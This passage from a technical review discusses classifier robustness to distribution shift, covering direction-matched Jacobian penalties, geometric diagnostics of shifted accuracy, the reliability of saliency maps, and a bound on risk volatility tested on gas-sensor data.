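Rajput's theorems do not cover deep networks, and he presents his experiments on deep networks as separate evidence. The experiments span seven domains, including images, speech, molecules and program code. In the headline comparison, at least one penalty beat training without a penalty on each of the 15 main measures. But the winning penalty differs between measures, and several measures come from the same dataset, so this is not evidence for any one method.

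The clearest support for matching comes from a test on small clothing images with noise added along 16 known directions. When Rajput blocked the chosen directions outright, the results ranked in the order the theory predicted. When a training penalty was used instead, most of the difference disappeared. The table shows these two tests and four others in which direction mattered little or matching did not perform best.

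| Test | Measure | No penalty | Even | Matched | Wrong directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing, directions blocked | accuracy | 39.9% | 65.5% | 75.8% | 44.1% |
| Clothing, training penalty | accuracy | 44.0% | 61.6% | 64.6% | 61.8% |
| Activity from motion sensors | balanced accuracy | 27.9% | 40.8% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Depth from photographs | relative error (lower is better) | 0.242 | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.211 |
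| Speech recognition | word error rate (lower is better) | 23.3% | not reported | 14.6% | 14.0% |
| Human pose, heavy occlusion | body points located | 34.0% | 28.0% | 33.5% | not reported |

On the clothing pictures, the matched penalty's three-point lead over the other two is about the size of the variation between training runs. The penalty on the wrong directions had the lowest error for both depth and speech. More seriously, a second speech run with no penalty, on the same data, had a word error rate of 13.9%, lower than with any of the penalties. The apparent improvement from 23.3% to 14.6% so can't be credited to matching, although it is counted as a win in the headline comparison.

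Direction did seem to matter in a test on program code, where a network had to recognize whether two programs do the same thing after their variables were renamed. With a penalty on sensitivity to the parts of the input that represent names, the network kept 93.8% of its accuracy after the renaming. It kept 83.0% with no penalty and 73.8% with a penalty on the wrong parts. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is large. In this test, it was obvious in advance which parts of the input would change.

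The even penalty, which Rajput recommends as the default, also has a mixed record. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet with moderate corruptions, it raised accuracy from 82.9% to 87.2%, with 20% more training. On CIFAR-10 with Gaussian noise, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 73.6%, about the same as the matched penalty's 73.8% (adversarial training remained far better under attack). But it hardly helped on a natural shift from photographs to sketches, where accuracy went from 38.8% to 39.3%. On a shift from video-game streets to real ones, the score for rare classes was 19.0 with the penalty and 21.3 without it, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. The theory gives no reason to expect a benefit under occlusion, because hiding part of a body is not a small random addition to the picture.

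An experiment on chest X-rays compares the effects on accuracy and on representations. Each figure comes from one training run.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case shifted accuracy | Movement of the representation under noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.7% | 62.5% | 22.5 |
| even penalty recipe without encoder matching | 90.2% | 66.9% | 16.0 |
| even penalty recipe with encoder matching | 89.1% | 69.2% | 9.7 |
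| virtual adversarial training | 92.6% | 81.7% | 13.4 |

Encoder matching gave the most stable representations, but virtual adversarial training, which smooths the output, had much better worst-case shifted accuracy. The choice between them therefore depends on whether the goal is a better classifier or stable feature vectors. The table also shows that the rest of the recipe, which includes noisy images, accounts for 4.4 of the 6.7 points gained over ordinary training.

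### Predicting shifted accuracy from geometry

If smoother representations made classifiers more robust, researchers might be able to judge robustness from the representations alone, without labelled pictures from the new conditions. Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tried this with checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. Most of their results concern a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

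For each class, they built a graph that links two pictures if each is among the other's nearest neighbours in the representation. They then computed two quantities. The first, which they call a torsion proxy, is the sum of the logarithms of the nonzero eigenvalues of the graph's normalized Laplacian, a matrix that describes its connections. It tends to be higher when there are more alternative routes between pictures. The second is Ollivier–Ricci curvature, which for linked pictures $u$ and $v$ is

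$$\kappa(u,v) = 1 - \frac{W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)}{d(u,v)}.$$

Here $d(u,v)$ is the distance between pictures $u$ and $v$ in the graph, and $W_1(\mu_u,\mu_v)$ is the average distance needed to move one picture's neighbours onto the other's. Curvature is high when the two neighbourhoods overlap. It describes how the pictures lie relative to each other, but does not measure how far one picture's representation moves when its pixels change.

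Checkpoints with lower torsion and higher curvature had higher shifted accuracy, with rank correlations of −0.88 and 0.68. Two simpler measures correlated with shifted accuracy at least as strongly. The correlation was −0.91 for the average length of the feature vectors and 0.93 for anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the vectors spread over directions. This weakens the paper's conclusion that the graphs capture something norm-based measures miss.

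A more basic problem is that all the checkpoints come from a network that is still learning. Shifted accuracy generally rises during training, so anything else that changes steadily over the same period will correlate with it. Suppose a geometric measure has a correlation of −0.88 with shifted accuracy and −0.93 with training time, and accuracy has a correlation of 0.93 with training time. The partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of time, is

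$$\frac{-0.88 - (-0.93)(0.93)}{\sqrt{(1-0.93^2)(1-0.93^2)}} \approx -0.11.$$

The strong relationship would almost vanish. Hazratian and Zia show that the correlations collapse when they shuffle the labels or rewire the graphs, so the measures do depend on how the classes are arranged. But the classes become better arranged as training proceeds, so time could still explain the correlations.

Choosing a checkpoint is a more practical test. On the CIFAR shift, selecting by torsion gave the last checkpoint, which was also the best, with 89.75% accuracy, so always taking the last one would have done equally well. Selecting by curvature gave epoch 60, with 71.25%, and a combined score gave epoch 160, with 86.25%. On corrupted pictures from another dataset, selecting by torsion gave epoch 20, which came within a point of the best. This is hard to reconcile with the first result, because Hazratian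 and Zia describe using the same checkpoints and computing the measures only from CIFAR-10 pictures, so torsion should give the same checkpoint both times.

The effect of training time also differs between parts of a network. *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026) reports that the early layers become robust near the start of training and then lose some of that robustness. The checkpoint study measured only near the final layer, so it could have missed this.

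Comparing finished networks avoids the problem of training time, but the networks differ in other ways. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that accuracy had a correlation of −0.65 with a measure of compression across 52 pretrained models. The correlation strengthened to −0.71 after controlling for model size, so size does not explain it, but training data or methods still might.

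Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, come closer to a fair comparison. They trained many networks with different settings but nearly identical clean accuracy, then fitted new final layers for classes the encoders had never seen. Encoders that represented each familiar class in fewer effective dimensions did worse on the new ones. They also compared public ImageNet models that have two sets of weights. Where the older set had higher-dimensional classes, it transferred better despite its lower clean accuracy. These results don't contradict the checkpoint study, because they concern new classes rather than new conditions for the same classes. But they do mean that tidier class clusters are not a safe general target for training.

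Correlations like these can help a developer decide which checkpoints to test first, but they can't show that changing the geometry would change the accuracy. Hazratian and Zia call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. A better test would train matched pairs of networks, one with a penalty on the geometric measure and one without, for the same time and to the same clean accuracy, and compare them on shifts held out from tuning.

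## Checking what the classifier relies on with saliency maps

A saliency map scores each pixel to indicate which parts of a picture affect the classifier's decision, which measures of a representation's geometry don't show. The map might reveal that a network recognises deer by the clearing around them, before images from a new camera site expose the problem. Researchers sometimes also present tidy maps as evidence that robustness training worked. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (Zhu, Zhang and Evans, 2020) does this for its attack-resistant representations.

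### Two ways to compute a map

The simplest map is the vanilla gradient, $\nabla f(x)$, the derivative of the winning class's score $f$ with respect to each pixel value. Integrated gradients compares the picture $x$ with a baseline picture $u$, usually a black one, and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

$$\phi_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x-u)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(u+\alpha(x-u)\big)\,d\alpha,$$

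where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The resulting scores add up to $f(x)-f(u)$.

Suppose the score for "red squirrel" is $f = x_1^2 + 2x_2$, where $x_1$ is background brightness and $x_2$ is fur redness, and the picture is $(0.5, 0.5)$. The gradient is $(2x_1, 2) = (1, 2)$, so the background counts half as much as the fur. Integrated gradients from a black baseline gives $(x_1^2, 2x_2) = (0.25, 1)$, so the background counts a quarter as much. Both maps are correct. The gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in this picture, while integrated gradients splits the total change in score from a black picture to this one between the two features.

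With a black baseline, integrated gradients always gives a black pixel a score of zero, however much the classifier would respond to a change there. For a linear classifier, darkening part of an image doesn't change the vanilla gradient but lowers the integrated-gradients scores in that part. A difference between the integrated-gradients maps for day and night images therefore doesn't prove that the classifier relies on different cues at night.

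### Why curvature makes a map unstable

The vanilla gradient is a slope, so its stability depends on curvature. For a twice-differentiable score,

$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla^2 f(x+t\delta)\,\delta\,dt.$$

If the matrix of second derivatives stretches no vector by more than a factor $M$ near the picture, changing the picture by $\delta$ changes the saliency map by at most $M\|\delta\|$. In the squirrel example, $M$ is 2, and brightening the background by 0.1 changes the gradient from $(1, 2)$ to $(1.2, 2)$.

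A saliency map can be unstable even when the classifier's output is smooth. Suppose the score depends on a single pixel $x$ as $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The score stays within 0.01 of a straight line, but its slope, which is the pixel's saliency, is $1+\cos(100x)$ and varies between 0 and 2. Changing the pixel from 0 to 0.031 raises the score by only about 0.031, yet the saliency falls from 2 to almost 0. Adversarial training penalises changes that raise the loss a lot, so a ripple this small could remain after training. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of 0, averages over the ripples and gives an attribution within 0.01 of $x$.

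Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive a bound for a single-layer score $f(x)=H(w\cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$, and the mean-value theorem gives

$$\|\nabla f(x')-\nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\|.$$

For integrated gradients, the corresponding factor in front of $\|x'-x\|$ is $\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|$. The first term, which depends on the slope $H'$, appears because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the picture, so the map changes with the picture even when $H$ has no curvature.

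This model is too simple to explain much of what happens in practice. Every vanilla gradient in it is a multiple of $w$, so curvature changes the strength of the map but not its pattern, whereas in a deep network the pattern can change too. Standard networks also use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, so no finite $M$ bounds the curvature there. The bound is a reason to try reducing curvature, but we need experiments to find out whether that makes real maps more stable.

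### Four checks on a map

Bhusal and colleagues measure sparsity with the Gini index. With the absolute scores of $d$ pixels sorted from smallest to largest, it is

$$G = 1-2\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{|\phi|_{(k)}}{\|\phi\|_1}\cdot\frac{d-k+0.5}{d}.$$

$G$ is 0 when all pixels have equal scores. If one pixel out of four has all the weight, $G$ is 0.75, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of pixels grows. $G$ doesn't depend on the pixels' positions, so it can be as high for a map concentrated on a patch of sky as for one concentrated on the fox.

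To measure stability under input noise, they add Gaussian noise that leaves the predicted class unchanged, then compare the saliency maps of the original and noisy inputs using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and is 1 for identical maps.

Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the map with the change in the class scores $z$:

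$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\big\|\big(\phi(x)-\phi(x')\big)/\phi(x)\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\,\epsilon_{\min}\big)}.$$

The division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, $x'$ ranges over nearby pictures with the same predicted class, and $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. A lower score is better.

ROAD tests faithfulness, meaning whether the highlighted pixels affect the decision. It removes the highest-scoring pixels first, fills the gaps with noisy estimates from their neighbours, and measures how far the output falls from its original value. The score is the sum of the falls after each of $L$ removals, divided by $L+1$. If the output drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the score is $(0.3+0.6)/3 = 0.3$. Higher is better, but a network that fails whenever any pixels are missing also scores well, so it helps to repeat the test with random pixels.

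ROS is hard to compare between networks. Adding 0.1 to both scores gives a relative change of 0.14 in the map $(1, 1)$ but 10 in the map $(1.99, 0.01)$. Sparse maps have many scores near zero, so they tend to have a higher, and therefore worse, ROS. ROS also divides by the change in the class scores, which adversarial training tends to shrink. If two maps change equally but one network's class scores change half as much, its ROS is twice as high. Adversarial training can therefore worsen ROS without making the maps less stable.

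### Smoothing the feature maps

Bhusal and colleagues tested whether smoothing inside the network would steady the maps. Their block takes the feature maps $A$ from an early layer, blurs each one with a fixed filter $\mathcal{G}$, mixes the blurred maps with learned weights, and adds the result to the original:

$$A + \mathrm{Conv}_{1\times1}\big(\mathcal{G}(A)\big).$$

Because the block adds $A$ back, fine detail still gets through.

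They compared ordinary training, PGD adversarial training, and adversarial training with this block. FMNIST contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training used an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1 and 40 steps on FMNIST and CIFAR-10, and a limit of 1/255 and 20 steps on ImageNette. They averaged the map scores over 1,000 test pictures that all three networks classified correctly. In the last three columns, the first number is for vanilla gradients and the second is for integrated gradients.

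| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity (Gini) | ROS (lower is better) | ROAD summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST, ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 / 0.77 | 11.03 / 7.26 | 0.22 / 0.32 |
| FMNIST, adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 / 0.83 | 13.12 / 9.19 | 0.21 / 0.31 |
| FMNIST, smoothed adversarial | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 / 0.82 | 11.77 / 8.56 | 0.23 / 0.28 |
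| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 / 0.61 | 2.33 / 4.25 | 0.20 / 0.42 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 / 0.71 | 2.55 / 4.48 | 0.23 / 0.49 |
| CIFAR-10, smoothed adversarial | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 / 0.71 | 2.54 / 4.36 | 0.24 / 0.49 |
| ImageNette, ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 / 0.63 | 2.74 / 5.56 | 0.13 / 0.33 |
| ImageNette, adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 / 0.66 | 2.88 / 5.60 | 0.13 / 0.40 |
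| ImageNette, smoothed adversarial | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 / 0.67 | 2.77 / 5.57 | 0.19 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser and raised ROS (lower is better) in all six comparisons. Smoothing then lowered ROS in all six, but often only slightly. With vanilla gradients, it reversed 1.35 points of the 2.09-point increase on FMNIST, but only 0.01 of the 0.22-point increase on CIFAR-10. Placing the smoothing block later in the CIFAR-10 network left ROS slightly higher than with no block. For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10, the paper's main table gives 4.36 for the smoothed network, while a later table gives 4.16, which would be better than ordinary training. The SSIM results are more consistent. Maps changed less under input noise after adversarial training, and less still with smoothing.

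A comparison of filters suggests that many of the ROS differences are noise. Bhusal and colleagues give a formula for the Gaussian filter's standard deviation based on the size of the picture. For a 32-pixel picture, the formula gives 5.15 pixels, but the filter is only three pixels wide, so its nine weights all lie between 0.110 and 0.114. A plain average is almost the same, since it weights each pixel by 0.111. Yet ROS for integrated gradients on FMNIST was 10.18 with a plain average, 8.56 with the Gaussian filter and 9.19 with no smoothing. In five of the six comparisons, the difference in ROS between the two filters was larger than the Gaussian filter's improvement over no smoothing. If Bhusal and colleagues used the formula as printed, the difference between the filters probably comes from chance variation between training runs, and repeated runs would be needed to show that smoothing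 lowers ROS at all.

The ImageNette networks are also poor examples of adversarial training. They lost more than 25 percentage points of clean accuracy and classified only 12 to 14% of attacked pictures correctly, while random guessing among the ten classes would get 10%.

In the human study, 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated vanilla-gradient maps for 20 FMNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures on a scale from 1 to 5, without knowing which network had produced each map.

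| Training | Enough information to understand the decision | Trust in the classification | Chosen as easiest to understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Smoothed adversarial | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Participants clearly found the smoothed maps easier to understand, but smoothing raised trust by only 0.06 points over adversarial training alone. Participants also didn't have to tell right classifications from wrong ones, so the study can't show whether the extra trust was deserved. Scoring the maps only on pictures that all three networks got right makes the comparison between networks fairer, but it also leaves out the errors that an ecologist would most want to catch. None of the pictures came from a shifted test set.

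### Comparing maps before and after a shift

The ecologists can compare saliency maps for clean and shifted versions of the same picture to see whether the shift changes what the classifier relies on.

1. Choose one class, such as the correct one, and explain its score in both versions. Otherwise a changed prediction changes the map simply because the two maps explain different classes.
2. Use the same method and settings for both maps, including the baseline for integrated gradients.
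3. If the shift moves pixels, apply the same movement to the clean picture's map. Leave out areas that only one version contains.
4. Take absolute values, rescale each map to sum to 1, and compare the two by rank correlation and SSIM.
5. Find out what counts as high or low agreement. Two lightly noised copies of the clean picture give a high reference value, and a network with random weights gives a low one.
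6. Outline the animal and measure how much of each map falls inside the outline.
7. Report the results separately for pictures that stayed right and pictures that became wrong, alongside accuracy on the full shifted set.

The third step matters because a map should move with the picture. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, write this condition as

$$\mathcal{A}(t(x)) \approx t(\mathcal{A}(x)),$$

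where $t$ is a flip or rotation and $\mathcal{A}$ produces the map. Suppose a row of four pixels has saliencies $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0)$, and the flipped picture has $(0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.07 as they stand, and 1 after the ecologists flip the first map. Rotations need more care. *Self-Interpretable Model with TransformationEquivariant Interpretation* (2021) notes that rotating a finished map fills its corners with zeros, while the map of a rotated picture has no such padding.

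Aligning the finished saliency maps is best, because aligning feature maps inside the network can fail. *Inability of spatial transformations of CNN feature maps to support invariant recognition* (2020) explains that transforming a picture usually changes which channels respond as well as where they respond, so moving the feature maps back is not enough to align them.

If a flip never changes a classifier's score, the vanilla gradient satisfies the condition exactly. A flip is a rearrangement $P$ of the pixels, so differentiating $f(Px)=f(x)$ gives $\nabla f(Px)=P\nabla f(x)$. Real classifiers are only roughly invariant, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (2023) found that agreement between aligned maps dropped when the classifier was even slightly less invariant. This can happen because, as the rippled function shows,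 a tiny difference in output can come with a large difference in slope. Disagreement between maps is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses different evidence.

### Tidy maps from bad classifiers

A saliency map can look convincing even when the classifier has learned nothing useful. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the maps changed. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks classified more than 95% of the training pictures correctly but did no better than chance on new ones.

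Vanilla gradients changed substantially in both tests. So did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the last convolutional layer's features and their effect on the class score. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the weights were random. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

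The integrated gradients map still showed a bird's outline when several blocks of the network had random weights, although the signs of the pixel scores no longer matched those in the original map. The method multiplies the gradient by the picture, which preserves much of the picture's structure whatever the weights are. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the maps of handwritten digits still showed the digits. An ecologist could easily accept such a map from a classifier that does no better than chance.

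Averaging can also make a saliency map cleaner without changing the classifier. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many noisy copies of a picture. *SAM* (2020) found that as the number of copies grew, an ordinary ResNet's maps became more like those of an adversarially trained one, although the ordinary network's weights, and so its accuracy, stayed the same.

The randomisation tests also have weaknesses. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed when pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. The results also depend on the similarity measure. In one test in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps before and after randomisation had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but an SSIM of only about 0.45 to 0.56. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves SSIM out of its randomisation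 test, citing earlier work that similarity scores can stay deceptively high because some of the picture's structure survives randomisation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both kinds of test and still be useless for the task at hand.

### Maps and shifted accuracy on the same networks

The most direct test of whether plausible saliency maps accompany correct decisions after a shift comes from chest X-rays. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer at one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding.

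To measure a map's plausibility, they divided the share of the map inside the chest region by the share of the picture that region covers. They then checked how often a correct positive decision scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps reached 0.484 at the training hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. A simple measure of confidence, the distance of the network's score from its decision threshold, did better at both, with 0.646 and 0.685. Much of the difference between hospitals came from which findings the network reported. Within individual findings, the typical figures for the maps were only 0.51 and 0.53.

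An error detector that combined plausibility with confidence did no better. When fitted at the training hospital, it gave plausibility a small negative weight, which had the wrong sign for Hanoi, and its figure there fell by 0.023. Keeping the most confident half of DenseNet-121's positive decisions reduced the share of wrong ones in Hanoi from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most plausible maps reduced it only to 50.3%.

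These maps had passed the weight-randomisation test, so they depended on what the network had learned. They may still add little confidence because, in networks like DenseNet-121, the final score is the average of a class activation map across positions, plus a constant. Chapagai and colleagues point out that this map is an exact rearrangement of the score, so it isn't independent evidence about the decision. A change in the maps also did not mean worse performance in Hanoi. DenseNet-121's maps became less concentrated on the chest there for four of ten findings and more concentrated for none, yet it ranked X-rays by finding better on average, perhaps because the labels were cleaner.

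In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained networks to predict each pupil's recorded sex from American school portraits, then tested them on portraits from later years. As they extended the training period, the saliency maps of a convolutional network narrowed to two spots at the eyes, while those of a multilayer perceptron, which has no built-in information about position, stayed spread over the whole picture. On later years, accuracy fell from about 92.8% to 79.0% for the best convolutional networks and from 69.3% to about 62% for the smallest perceptron. Holzinger and Colletti argue that precise local features make a network accurate but also make it depend on the period it was trained on. However, the convolutional networks were still far more accurate on the later years, and both kinds of network lost about a third of their advantage over chance, which is about 50%.

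Some evidence links stable saliency maps to better generalisation. *Measuring Robustness of Speech Recognition from MEG Signals Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, among classifiers of brain recordings, the maps of networks that generalised better correlated above 0.95 between validation and test data, compared with less than 0.6 for the others. But the two groups differed in whether they used instance normalisation, which rescales each recording separately. This could have improved both the maps and the accuracy, so the result doesn't show that stable maps would predict accuracy among networks that all use it.

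Training networks to produce consistent saliency maps has so far improved accuracy slightly. Jiao and colleagues argue that gradient maps can agree even when the evidence behind the decision changes, so they search for small regions that are enough on their own to preserve the prediction. They then train the network to rely on corresponding regions when the image is flipped or rotated. On a vision transformer, this raised a measure of map stability from 0.14 to 0.27. On two convolutional networks, mean accuracy on transformed images rose by 0.55 and 0.33 points, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.30 points.

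Using saliency maps to guide adversarial training carries a different risk. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, leave the salient pixels unaltered and attack only the rest. They report better clean accuracy and equal or better accuracy under attack, but neither result measures accuracy under a natural shift. If the map comes from a network that relies on the clearing, this method would leave the clearing unaltered and could reinforce that reliance.

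Saliency maps are most useful to the ecologists for suggesting cues to test. If the maps for deer keep highlighting the clearing, the ecologists can paste the same deer onto backgrounds from other sites and measure how many the classifier still gets right. They should run this test even when the maps highlight only the deer, because saliency maps can't replace measuring worst-case shifted accuracy.

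## Keeping a fixed classifier stable as its inputs change over time

As the inputs to a frozen classifier drift, its score changes at a rate equal to the Jacobian times the input's velocity. Landers uses this product to bound how much the classifier's performance can vary over time, and turns the bound into a training penalty. The paper is a single-author preprint from 2026, and its experiments use sensor and weather readings rather than images.

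### A bound on risk volatility

The risk $r(t)$ is the average loss on the inputs that arrive at time $t$. Risk volatility is the variance of $r(U)$, where $U$ is a moment drawn uniformly from a deployment of length $T$. A classifier whose average loss is 0.5 for half the deployment and 1.5 for the other half has a volatility of 0.25, while a worse classifier whose average loss is 1.5 throughout has a volatility of zero.

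The bound has two steps. The first is a classical inequality about functions of time:

$$\operatorname{Var}(r(U)) \le \frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T r'(t)^2\,dt.$$

A risk that changes slowly throughout can't stray far from its own average. The second step relates the rate of change $r'(t)$ to the classifier. Landers assumes that, along the path the inputs take, the expected loss for an input changes at most $\beta$ times as fast as its score. For a two-class classifier with cross-entropy loss and fixed label probabilities, $\beta$ is 1. Let $g_t = \|J_f(X_t)\,\dot X_t\|$ be the speed at which the score changes at time $t$. Substituting into the first inequality gives

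$$\operatorname{Var}(r(U)) \le \Big(\frac{\beta T}{\pi}\Big)^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_U^2\big],$$

where the expectation averages over both the inputs and the random moment $U$.

Suppose the score is $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, where $x_1$ is brightness and $x_2$ is blur, so the Jacobian is $(3, 0.1)$. The bound uses the squares of these entries, 9 and 0.01, which differ by a factor of 900. With $\beta = 1$, $T = 1$ and a constant speed of 1, the volatility is at most 0.91 if only brightness drifts and 0.001 if only blur does. If the loss rises exactly as fast as the score, the true volatility under the brightness drift is $9/12 = 0.75$, so the bound is fairly tight here.

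The size of the drift alone is therefore a poor guide to how much the score will vary. Raising brightness by 0.1 while lowering blur by 3 is a large movement, but it leaves this score unchanged. Speed alone is also a poor guide. If the inputs cover a distance $D$ at constant speed in a direction with slope $s$, the bound is $\beta^2 s^2 D^2/\pi^2$, whatever the value of $T$. Dust that dims the picture over a year can do as much harm as dusk, if both dim it by the same amount.

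### What the assumptions exclude

The bound applies only when the inputs move along a continuous path, so it covers a lens that gets dirtier every week but not a new camera that the ecologists install overnight. It also excludes concept shift, where the risk of a given picture changes even though the picture and its score stay the same.

The assumption about $\beta$ is more restrictive than it looks, because it can fail under pure covariate shift. Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a probability of 0.9 on every picture in some region of the input space, so its Jacobian there is zero. At one end of the region, 90% of the pictures show foxes and the rest show badgers. At the other end, only 50% show foxes. As the inputs drift from the first end to the second, the expected cross-entropy rises from 0.33 to 1.20, even though the classifier's score and the correct label probabilities for each picture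 stay the same.

Landers handles this with a remainder term $q_t$, which measures how fast the risk changes because the inputs move to places with different label probabilities. The bound becomes

$$\operatorname{Var}(r(U)) \le 2\Big(\frac{T}{\pi}\Big)^2\Big(\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[g_U^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[q_U^2\big]\Big).$$

Smoothness training can shrink the first expectation but generally does not control the second. Reducing the second requires new labels, adaptation or a better model.

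In a simulation, a single input moved from 0 to 2, and the probability of the positive label was $\sigma(1+cx)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $c$ sets how strongly the label depends on the input. With $c = 0$, penalising the slope along the drift cut volatility from 0.0092 to almost nothing. With $c = 2$, the penalised score was still nearly flat, but volatility was 0.0055. In all 400 penalised runs with $c$ above zero, the bound held only when it included the remainder.

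### Penalising the expected drift

If the inputs mostly drift in a few known directions, it makes sense to flatten the score along those directions. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be perpendicular unit vectors along the expected drift, and let $b_1, b_2, \dots$ be perpendicular unit vectors that cover all the other directions. Landers adds a penalty to the training loss that amounts to

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lambda_\parallel\sum_i\|J_f(x)\,a_i\|^2 + \lambda_\perp\sum_j\|J_f(x)\,b_j\|^2\Big],$$

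where $\lambda_\perp$ is never larger than $\lambda_\parallel$. Equal weights give the ordinary Jacobian penalty, which is even in all directions. Setting $\lambda_\perp$ to zero penalises only the expected drift. A small positive $\lambda_\perp$ is a guard against having estimated the wrong directions, the danger that Rajput's coverage theorem describes.

In the example with Jacobian $(3, 0.1)$, suppose the developers expect blur to drift, but brightness drifts instead. Without a guard, a penalty with $\lambda_\parallel = 1$ is only 0.01, so training does almost nothing to flatten the response to brightness. A guard of $\lambda_\perp = 0.1$ adds 0.9. If the developers correctly expect brightness to drift, the guard changes little, raising the penalty from 9 to 9.001.

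Landers tested the effect of penalising the wrong direction, using synthetic data with one stable feature and one drifting feature. Average volatility was 0.00024 with a penalty on the true drift, 0.00043 with a penalty applied evenly across directions, and 0.00325 with ordinary training. Rotating the penalised direction by 20 degrees raised volatility by a factor of 1.39, and penalising only the stable feature raised it by a factor of almost 30.

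### Three years of gas-sensor readings

The main field test uses readings from 16 metal-oxide gas sensors, collected in ten chronological batches over three years. Each sensor supplies eight features, so each input has 128 dimensions. A small network has to identify which of five gases is present. Landers trained the network on batches 1 and 2, tuned it on batches 3 to 5, then froze it for batches 6 to 10.

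He estimated the drift directions from batches 1 to 5 alone. Gas concentrations varied between batches, so differences in average readings would have reflected those changes as well as sensor ageing. To correct for this, he fitted each feature as a quadratic function of log concentration, separately for each gas, and subtracted the fit. He then averaged the residuals in each batch and took the differences between consecutive batches. This gave four drift directions, and using all four worked best on the tuning data.

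The accuracy in the table is the average over the five gases. Each figure is a mean over ten training runs, and volatility is the variance of the cross-entropy over the five later batches.

| Penalty | $\lambda_\perp$, $\lambda_\parallel$ | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Volatility | Cross-entropy in the last batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0 | 57.6% | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 |
| even | 1, 1 | 50.3% | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 |
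| expected drift only | 0, 1 | 68.0% | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 |
| drift with guard, tuned for cross-entropy | 0.003, 3 | 66.0% | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 |
| drift with guard, tuned for stability | 0.3, 10 | 60.0% | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 |

The even penalty gave by far the steadiest risk but the lowest accuracy, lower even than with no penalty. Penalising only the expected drift gave the highest accuracy. Adding a guard lowered accuracy somewhat but greatly improved cross-entropy and volatility. The guarded version tuned for cross-entropy beat the unguarded one on both measures in all ten runs.

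The network with no penalty identifies the right gas 57.6% of the time, but its cross-entropy is worse than the $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ produced by giving each of the five gases a probability of 20%. It must often assign high probability to the wrong gas. Dividing all its scores by a suitable constant would lower its cross-entropy, and probably its volatility, without changing any decisions. Some of the improvement from every penalty could therefore come from smaller scores, and a comparison with a rescaled version of the network with no penalty would show how much. Rescaling can't explain the rise in accuracy from 57.6% to 68.0%.

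The choice of directions mattered. Four random directions out of 128 gave a cross-entropy of 2.117 and an accuracy of 57.4%, about the same as no penalty. Using only the first estimated direction didn't help either, with a cross-entropy of 2.158. Adding the second lowered it to 1.452, the third to 1.330, and the fourth to 1.244.

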